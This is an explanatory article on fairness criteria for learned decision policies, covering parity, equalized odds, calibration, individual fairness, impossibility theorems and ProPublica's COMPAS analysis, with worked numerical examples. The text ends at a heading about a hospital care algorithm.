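# Fairness constraints in learned decision policies, their trade-offs and how they are evaluated

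## How learned decision policies come to discriminate

A learned decision policy is a rule, derived from data by a computer, that turns information about a person or situation into an action, such as approving a loan, offering an interview, opening an investigation or showing an advertisement. Lenders and insurers have long relied on statistical rules. Employers now use learned ones to filter résumés, and US courts consult statistical risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Researchers who work on fairness in machine learning study whether such policies discriminate against protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or the designer forbids discrimination. They also study fairness constraints, which are conditions on how a policy treats groups or individuals that it must meet while serving its main goal, such as profit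 or health.

The question of how to measure unfairness in decisions is older than machine learning. Researchers argued about it for more than a decade after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. By the end of the 1970s they had largely dropped it, in part because nobody could say which of the competing definitions to prefer. After 2016, interest rose sharply again and the competing definitions returned.

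A policy that learns from past decisions and outcomes tends to pick up whatever was wrong with them, but it is not necessarily worse than the people it replaces. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022, chapter 1, *Introduction*) cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate than human judgment.

### From a score to a policy

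The simplest learned policy makes one decision per person. A learning algorithm uses past cases to estimate the probability of some outcome for a new applicant, such as repaying a loan. This estimate is the applicant's score, and the decision maker approves everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold. The best threshold depends on costs. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan loses 4, a loan to an applicant with repayment probability p earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

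*Classification*, the textbook's chapter on these methods, points out that they make the large assumption that a decision does not influence the outcome. This assumption fails when a college tutors the students it predicts will drop out, because tutoring can change whether they do.

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts repeatedly. At each step it observes the current situation (the state), takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) distinguishes bandit problems, which have a single state and involve finding the best of several options by trying them, from Markov decision processes, in which actions also affect future states. A lender can therefore use reinforcement learning to consider how its lending policy would affect its pool of applicants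 over ten years, whereas a classifier predicts whether a given applicant will repay. According to Reuel and Ma, most fairness research has dealt with one-shot classification, and the usual definitions of fairness come from that work.

### The same decisions on four measures

Suppose a lender receives 200 applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 50 people would repay a loan, in group B only 20. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. Suppose also that someone knows what the refused applicants would have done, which no real lender does. A confusion matrix sorts the decisions by the true outcome:

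| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Refused | 10 | 40 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

Four measures follow from it.

| Measure | Meaning here | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of all applicants who get a loan | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| True positive rate | share of repayers who get a loan | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
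| False positive rate | share of defaulters who get a loan | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | share of approved applicants who repay | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

Here, "positive" means "would repay". Many credit models instead treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

Let D = 1 denote an approval, Y = 1 an applicant who would repay, and G the applicant's group. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B). The lender fails this criterion because its selection rates differ by 18 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), so that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Equalized odds requires this and equal false positive rates, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised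 Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, and the lender meets both exactly.

Calibration requires that a given score s correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in every group, so Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G) must not depend on G. If we treat "approved" and "refused" as the only two scores, they are not calibrated, because 80% of approved borrowers repay in group A and 50% in group B.

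In the same 200 decisions, group B looks disadvantaged if we compare selection rates and equally treated if we compare error rates. It looks favoured if we compare positive predictive values, since the lender seems to accept much worse risks from that group.

Hardt and colleagues object that statistical parity lets a lender choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They also object that parity rules out even a perfect policy, which in the example would approve exactly the 50 people in group A and the 20 in group B who repay. To reach parity by approving 50 people in group B, the lender would have to approve 18 more, and only four of the remaining applicants would repay, so at least 14 of the new loans would default. The lender could instead refuse 18 more people in group A. This is called levelling down, and it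 closes the gap without benefiting anyone in group B.

Equalized odds allows a perfectly accurate policy. Its advocates also like that a decision maker who predicts badly for one group loses by it, and so has a reason to collect better data. But when base rates differ, the most accurate policy available will usually have different error rates in the two groups, so enforcing equality means making worse decisions for some group than one could. *Classification* partly answers this objection by arguing that unequal error rates at least raise the question of who is harmed by the mistakes, which is often a group that was already worse off.

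Learned models tend to be calibrated even without a fairness constraint. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained without one to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, and for men and women. Calibration is therefore rather weak evidence that a designer took any care over fairness. Benger and Ligett also write in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration within groups and equalized odds are incompatible except in trivial cases.

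### Fairness to individuals

All the criteria so far are averages over groups, and a person whom the lender has refused may not care much about averages. Individual fairness requires that a policy treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this exact. They assume a metric d(x, y), a number that expresses how different two people are for the task at hand. The policy M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and the distance between two people's probabilities may not exceed the distance between the people:

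D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, two applicants at distance 0.05 may differ in their chance of approval by at most five percentage points. A hard threshold normally breaks this limit for applicants just on either side of it, since one who scores 0.801 is certain to be approved and one who scores 0.799 is certain to be refused. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the policy randomise. Given the metric, finding the most useful policy that satisfies the limit is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

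The difficulty is obtaining a metric for how similar two people are. For example, it is unclear whether a student with middling grades who worked nights is more similar to another student with middling grades or to one with good grades who didn't have to work. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they expect comparisons across groups, which matter most here, to need human insight. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that people who are similar in one context may not be similar in another, so the metric has to be worked out again for each application. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes that experts score only a small sample of pairs, which is more realistic, but no sample can guarantee fairness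 for every pair.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same, or equally probable, had that person belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how the protected characteristic, the recorded features and some unobserved background factors are causally related. An evaluator infers the background factors from the person's record, changes the protected characteristic, and uses the equations to update everything that depends on it, which may include neighbourhood, school and income. The evaluator then checks whether the decision changes.

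In a much cruder counterfactual test, an auditor changes only the apparent group membership and leaves the rest of the application alone. This test is easily confused with counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates counterfactual fairness with a loan applicant whose race or gender differs while all other attributes stay constant, which is the cruder test. A policy that is not given an applicant's race passes this test if the auditor changes only the race field. It can still fail Kusner and colleagues' criterion if race has influenced the address or income that the policy uses.

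Counterfactual fairness is hard to apply because nobody observes the counterfactual world. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds count and how close they are to the actual one, and the data won't settle that choice. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that for any policy that satisfies statistical parity but ignores counterfactual assumptions, an adversary can find a causal model that fits the data perfectly and makes the policy counterfactually unfair. Silva, who helped invent the criterion, means this as a clarification, but it is a problem for auditors because two experts with the same data and different causal diagrams can reach opposite verdicts.

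### How bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, open with two hypothetical examples showing that more data corrects some causes of discrimination but not others. In the first, a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's because its training data included too few women, and adding photographs of women improves it. In the second, a model trained on human ratings of job candidates seldom predicts that a woman is suitable. Adding data on women doesn't help, because the ratings are themselves a skewed measure of who is qualified, and more of them only repeat the error.

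Biased labels of this second sort are probably the most serious problem, because a policy can predict the label accurately and still misjudge what the label stands for, as when arrest records stand in for crime or performance reviews for good work. These labels also distort the fairness measures. Suppose group B's numbers in the table came from hiring, with Y = 1 meaning that a manager rated the worker as good. Suppose also that managers gave poor ratings to 10 good workers in group B, and that the policy selects 20% of them, the same rate as for everyone else with a poor rating. Group B then has 30 good workers, of whom the policy selects 16 + 2 = 18, a true positive rate of 60%. An auditor who has only the ratings will still compute 80% for both groups and conclude that the policy satisfies equal opportunity.

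Even when labels are accurate, people can disagree about whether a difference between groups reflects discrimination. *Introduction* describes a toy hiring model in which one group has lower job ratings, and lists prejudiced managers, an unwelcoming workplace and worse schools years earlier as possible causes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist. Whether it should exist is a judgment from outside the data, so someone who takes the recorded difference at face value will see a legitimate base rate where someone else sees the effects of discrimination.

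Labels are also often systematically missing, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, treats this as a basic flaw in the usual practice of training on past records as if they were a random sample. If a lender has always refused applicants from some district, its records contain no evidence that the refusals were mistaken, and retraining on them won't provide any. Kilbertus proposes policies that explore by approving some uncertain applicants at random, so that the lender can observe their outcomes. The missing labels also limit evaluation, since the lender's own records would contain only the approved row of the table. It can compute the positive predictive value from that row, but not the true positive rate, so it cannot tell from its own records whether it offers equal opportunity.

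Learned policies often make more mistakes on groups that are poorly represented in their training data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it did worse on pictures from India and Pakistan for categories such as "bridegroom". The mistakes can be systematic. *Introduction* gives the example of a system that looks for fake accounts by their names. An unusual name is a warning sign in a population where most people share a small stock of names, but where unique names are normal, a very common name may be more suspicious. A model trained mostly on the first population will wrongly treat unique names in the second as suspicious and common ones as safe. The overall error rate hides such mistakes when the affected group is small. If a model has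 a 3% error rate on a majority of 95% and a 43% error rate on the remaining 5%, its overall error rate is only 5%.

A policy can also come to discriminate through feedback, when its decisions shape the data it is later trained on. Lum and Isaac applied a published predictive policing algorithm to police records from Oakland in 2016. As *Introduction* recounts, the algorithm did not use race explicitly, but it would have targeted Black people for drug policing at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. When their simulation added the resulting arrests to the data, policing concentrated further on the same areas. Feedback can also undermine a well-meant constraint. Dwork and colleagues describe a business that fills its quota from a protected group with random members instead of qualified ones. These members do badly, and the business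 then has data that makes the group look like a poor risk.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

Keeping race or sex out of the data, which researchers call fairness through blindness or unawareness, fails to prevent discrimination mainly because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. Sometimes a single proxy, such as neighbourhood, carries most of it. In redlining, lenders denied or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour. In 2016, white residents of many US cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified for Amazon's free same-day delivery, although Amazon said that race had not been an explicit factor.

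Many features together can reveal a protected characteristic even when none of them does so alone. *Classification* mentions that visiting the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such weak clues. Suppose two groups of equal size differ on each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the features are independent and normally distributed. The best guess of a person's group is then correct 52% of the time with one feature, 69% with a hundred, and 94% with a thousand. If the protected characteristic helps to predict the outcome, a learning algorithm with a thousand such features can largely reconstruct it even if nobody asked it to.

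Deleting the proxies as well usually doesn't solve the problem, because many of them are relevant to the decision. For example, the age at which someone started programming correlates with sex, but it also helps predict how well they program.

Withholding a protected attribute from a decision policy can create a disparity. In a hypothetical example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer finds that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose the taste for red is X = U + R, where U is aggressiveness and R is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and accidents depend only on U. Two drivers with U = 1 are equally safe, but X is 2 for the one who belongs to that race and 1 for the other. An insurer that sees only X charges the first driver more, while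 one that also sees R can calculate U = X − R and charge both the same.

A lender or insurer that holds no group data cannot compute any of the measures in the table above, so it would not notice if its policy discriminated.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. Blindness protects a decision maker against the charge of explicit disparate treatment but, for the reasons just given, does little about disparate impact. Correcting disparate impact can in turn lead to disparate treatment. The lender in the example approves group B at 0.64 times the rate of group A, and a US rule of thumb for hiring flags anything below 0.8. The lender could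 lower the threshold for group B, but then two applicants with the same score would get different answers because of their group, which looks very much like disparate treatment. Hardt and colleagues' method for reaching equalized odds has the same problem, because it leaves the score unchanged and sets thresholds by group, partly at random where necessary. Barocas and colleagues say only that the two doctrines "appear to create a tension", and their caution seems right, because some rules help a group without mentioning it. Texas guarantees a place at its state-funded universities to every student in the top ten percent of a high school class. The rule ignores race and promotes racial diversity only because the high schools are segregated.

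## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between fairness criteria

In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that courts consult, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (now Equivant), which sells the score, answered that the score predicts reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. Both sides had their main numbers roughly right but used different fairness criteria. Several research teams soon proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both criteria when the groups' reoffending rates differ.

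COMPAS is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, its scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not an explicit input. Its developer, Northpointe, does not publish the calculation, so defendants cannot check what determines their scores. Officials in Broward County, Florida, mainly use COMPAS to decide whether to release someone before trial.

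### The Broward County data

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom COMPAS had rated in the county in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept the 11,757 pretrial cases and matched them by name and date of birth with criminal records up to April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as reoffending if police booked them into jail within two years for a new offence other than a traffic ticket.

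COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. "Positive" here means "reoffends", so a false positive is someone labelled higher risk who did not reoffend.

| | Black: reoffended | Black: did not | White: reoffended | White: did not |
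|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low risk | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasized that the score's errors differed by race. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a higher-risk label as white defendants who did not, while 48% of white defendants who did reoffend got a low-risk label, compared with 28% of Black defendants. Counting only "high" scores as positive made the ratio of false positive rates larger: the rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

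Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, criminal justice researchers who stressed that they were not advocating for COMPAS, also defended it against the charge of bias. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they compared reoffending rates within each risk band. In the low band 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants reoffended, in the medium band 53% and 56%, and in the high band 73% and 75%. By these figures, COMPAS was slightly lenient towards Black defendants.

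ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* relied partly on the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. This is a mistake. In ProPublica's own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score should raise the estimated chance of reoffending above the group's base rate, and Black defendants had a higher base rate.

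The deeper disagreement was about which people to compare. Comparing false positive rates means comparing people who did not reoffend, so this measure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend. Positive predictive value is calculated among people the score flagged. A judge cares more about this measure, because the judge knows whether a defendant was flagged but not whether they will reoffend.

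### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a short identity connects the two sides' measures. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The score flags a share of these equal to the true positive rate (TPR), which gives the number of true positives:

TP = TPR × p × N

Among flagged people, a share PPV (the positive predictive value) reoffend and a share 1 − PPV do not. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive:

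FP = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × p × N

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 40%, and that a score has a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 60% in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Since these 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, it also flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and 160 of the 600 others, a false positive rate of 27%. The false positive rates can be made equal only if the true positive rates or the predictive values differ. The lender in the previous section had equal error rates but predictive values of 80% and 50%.

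The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any yes-or-no classification, including Amsterdam's welfare model, which a later section covers. It also separates the causes of the gap in Broward County, where the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63 and the difference in true positive rates a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants contributes a factor of 0.85, which lowers the ratio. The difference in base rates made some imbalance in error rates inevitable for any score with equal predictive values, but a good part of the imbalance ProPublica found arose because COMPAS flagged a much larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

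Chouldechova also calculated the effect of removing the gap in false positives while holding the predictive value for Black defendants at 59%, the level for white defendants. The score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for example by using different cut-offs for the two groups. Allowing even a small difference in predictive value makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

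The gap matters most when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. If a hypothetical court gave the minimum sentence to low-risk defendants and the maximum to the rest, the average sentences of people who would not reoffend would differ between the groups by the sentencing range times the gap in false positive rates. With a range of zero to twelve months and the Broward figures, the difference would be about two and a half months. Where a high score brings help instead of punishment, a false positive may benefit the person. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap in false positives. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, the odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not.

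### The theorem for risk scores

A score usually has more than two values, and one might hope that the conflict comes from squeezing it into two labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They consider scores that are meant as probabilities and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group with score v, a share v has the outcome.
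- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions correspond to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if perfect prediction is possible, meaning that the available data determine with certainty who has the outcome.

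The proof needs little more than counting. Let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of people who will. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the scores in any group add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so the average score in a group equals its base rate p:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

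With a base rate of 50%, this gives x = 1 − y, and with a base rate of 40%, it gives x = ⅔(1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every reoffender must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so other solutions are possible.

When groups have equal base rates, some score always meets all three conditions, but it may be one that gives everyone the same number, which is of no use to a judge. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the same limits apply to human judges' estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

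Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration. Calibration ties each group's average score to its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score, as statistical parity requires. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reports that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible, and that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration.

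Educational testing researchers had found similar conflicts around 1970. In 1968, Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if it consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for some group, which is close to a demand for calibration. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a school using a test that passes this check can still admit a smaller share of the lower-scoring group than would have succeeded. The same year, Richard Darlington showed that the leading definitions generally contradict one another. Cleary's approach became the usual one, and Flores and colleagues complain that ProPublica ignored the testing profession's standards for detecting bias. Their point about customary practice is fair, but ProPublica's objection is much like Thorndike's, and having a standard doesn't resolve it.

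### What equal error rates cost

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, treated bail as an optimisation problem. They assumed that detaining someone prevents a violent crime with probability equal to that person's risk, and that every detention has the same social cost c, measured in crimes prevented. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. Under statistical parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule is to detain the riskiest people in each group, generally with a different threshold for each group.

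"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates how fairness constraints affect public safety. It uses ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants and its own model, trained to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. It compares rules that each detain 30% of defendants. The rule that considered only public safety detained 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants.

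| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (statistical parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the safety-only rule would have released the person. A 7% increase means 7% of the violent crime expected under that rule, not 7% of all defendants. Every rule detains the same number of people, so a rule that detains fewer dangerous defendants must detain more harmless ones. Equalising false positive rates in this way therefore shifts needless detention from Black to white defendants and slightly increases the total.

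These estimates depend on the decision to keep detention at 30%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention ways to reduce the harm of errors without separate thresholds, such as detaining fewer people, collecting better data, or replacing jail with community supervision. Separate thresholds would also raise the problem of disparate treatment, and US courts would probably review them under strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard.

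A less ambitious compromise is to keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that this is sometimes possible but unattractive. They measure a score's false positive rate as the average score of people who do not reoffend. Suppose this average is 0.30 in one group and 0.20 in another, the second group's base rate is 0.40, and nobody can improve the predictions for the first group. Their method then replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the second group with that group's base rate. Replacing every score would raise the average among people who do not reoffend to 0.40, so replacing half of them raises it from 0.20 to 0.30.

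The result is calibrated and equal, but it achieves equality by levelling down. Pleiss and colleagues proved that, given the best available predictions for each group, no method can meet both requirements with fewer errors. Even so, it would be hard to justify to a defendant that the court had a good estimate of their risk and ignored it at random.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the compromise on three datasets. When they equalised false negatives for men and women in predictions of income, the gap in false positives grew. For heart disease, they equalised a weighted sum of both errors between middle-aged and older adults, and this made the predictions only slightly worse because the two groups' errors were nearly equal to begin with. The compromise was impossible on the COMPAS data. A calibrated score for white defendants has its highest possible false positive rate, in this averaged sense,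 when it gives everyone the base rate, and that was still lower than the rate for Black defendants. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates, and they think the most useful remedy is better data or better features for the group with the worse predictions.

### How severe the conflict is in practice

The theorems concern criteria that hold exactly or almost exactly, but predictive values don't need to match exactly. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Bell and colleagues, who found across 18 real datasets that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. This is compatible with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which limits how small all the gaps between groups can be at once but allows moderate ones.

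The size of the remaining gaps depends on the base rates and on the accuracy of the predictions. With Broward County's base rates, a classification with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 33% in both groups would have predictive values of 66% for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. A judge should probably care about that 12-point difference. If the true positive rate were 90% and the false positive rate 5%, the predictive values would be 95% and 92%, and few people would object. The conflict is serious for COMPAS partly because it is not very accurate. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the risk bands ranked them correctly only about 63% of the time.

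*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that an evaluator who reports only one measure can miss the conflict. It also cites Sariola and colleagues (2026), who found that resampling hiring data until the groups had equal base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study. Equalizing base rates in the training data does not help if they still differ between the groups to which the policy is applied. However, a policy that changes how people behave can change the base rates themselves, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal predictive values can then coexist. The section on a simulated lender returns to policies of this kind.

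One can also require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows when a single threshold on a calibrated score can yield equal error rates. For example, among the people flagged by the classification with rates of 60% and 33%, 66% of Black and 54% of white defendants reoffend. Among those it does not flag, 39% and 28% do. If each defendant's score is the percentage for their race and label, the four scores are calibrated, and a judge who detains everyone above 50% without looking at race will reproduce the equal error rates. A threshold of 60% would not, because the white defendants with a score of 54% fall below it.

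In general, the threshold must lie between the reoffending rates of flagged and unflagged people in both groups. This is easier to achieve when the data are more informative. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method removes the error gaps between groups from COMPAS while keeping the score calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found calibration incompatible with equal errors on COMPAS data, but they measured errors by average scores, whereas Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar count wrong decisions.

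This is an exception to the usual summary of the theorems, although it mostly moves the trade-off elsewhere. The judge can ignore race only because the designer of the score took it into account. Two defendants with the same estimated risk under the best available model may get different scores because of their race, and the predictive values still differ by 12 points in the example. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates generally require departures from the most accurate decisions, and that calibrating the score doesn't change this.

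A calibrated score can still give two groups different predictive values at a given threshold, because flagged people in one group may score further above it than those in the other. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for choosing decisions that have equal predictive values across groups. If the scores are off by at most two percentage points, the predictive values under this method will differ by at most four.

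### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Some critics of ProPublica deny there is much of a dilemma, because they doubt that unequal error rates are unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that a group's error rates depend on its whole distribution of risk, even when the decision maker applies one threshold to everyone. They call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over people far from the threshold, so they are a poor measure of how the policy treats people close to it.

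Two groups with equal base rates can have different false positive rates even when a forecaster uses all the available information and applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose one room contains 100 coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. A second room also contains 100 coins, but half land heads 60% of the time and half 40% of the time. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. A forecaster who knows every coin's bias predicts heads for each coin that is more likely to land heads. On average, this prediction is wrong for 5 of the 50 coins that land tails in the first room and 20 of the 50 in the second, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%.

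In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden uses an example with coins and rooms to argue that, of the common statistical criteria, only calibration within groups is a plausible requirement of fairness. Hedden reasons that fairness cannot require a criterion that a perfectly fair forecaster can violate. On this view, the impossibility theorems are correct but show only that a fair score may lack some properties that fairness does not require.

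The argument is strong against the claim that unequal error rates are unfair *in themselves*. It is weaker as a defence of COMPAS, because a coin's bias is fixed, whereas a defendant's estimated risk depends on which questions the designer asks and how well the answers predict behaviour in each group. Someone must also decide what to do with the estimate, and false positives harm people who would never have reoffended, even if the designer produced the estimate honestly.

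Calibration is also too weak to rule out deliberate discrimination, as another example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows. Suppose that 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and that a court detains everyone with a risk above 30%. A malicious designer uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones. Hedden could reply that calibration is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. But an auditor who checked only calibration would miss the discrimination, while one who compared false positive rates would at least see a disparity to investigate. Unequal error rates seem more useful as a reason to inspect a policy than as proof that it is unfair.

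### What the Broward data measure

All of these calculations rely on ProPublica's data and share its faults. Flores and colleagues object that the reporters used defendants awaiting trial to test scales meant for people on probation or parole. ProPublica answers that Broward County primarily uses the scores before trial. Its analysis is therefore a reasonable test of the county's practice, even if it does not test the tool as Northpointe intended it to be used.

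A more damaging criticism is that ProPublica's base rates were too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had applied their two-year rule unevenly. Among people with less than two years of follow-up, they dropped those who had not reoffended but kept many who had. Applying the same cut-off to everyone lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. The error barely changes the false positive and true positive rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. But the error does inflate the positive predictive values, so the 59% and 63% in ProPublica's table are too high.

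The data are also a questionable measure of reoffending, since they record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives probably reoffended without getting caught. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates are misleading too. Suppose 60% of each group reoffended, and police arrested 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County, without any difference in behaviour. A score calibrated to these arrests would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones, and the usual calibration check would not reveal this.

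Nobody knows the true arrest probabilities, but for violent crime there is some evidence against a distortion that large. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite Skeem and Lowenkamp's finding that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is in line with victims' reports and offenders' own reports. This supports the decision by Corbett-Davies and colleagues to predict only violent crime. It gives less support to the figures that started the dispute, which count any new offence that led to a jail booking, including misdemeanours.

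## A hospital care program that predicted the wrong thing

In Broward County, nobody could compare recorded arrests with the crimes people had actually committed, but hospitals keep several separate records of how ill their patients are, so researchers can check a health algorithm's predictions against other evidence of need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, checked a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

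### How the program used the score

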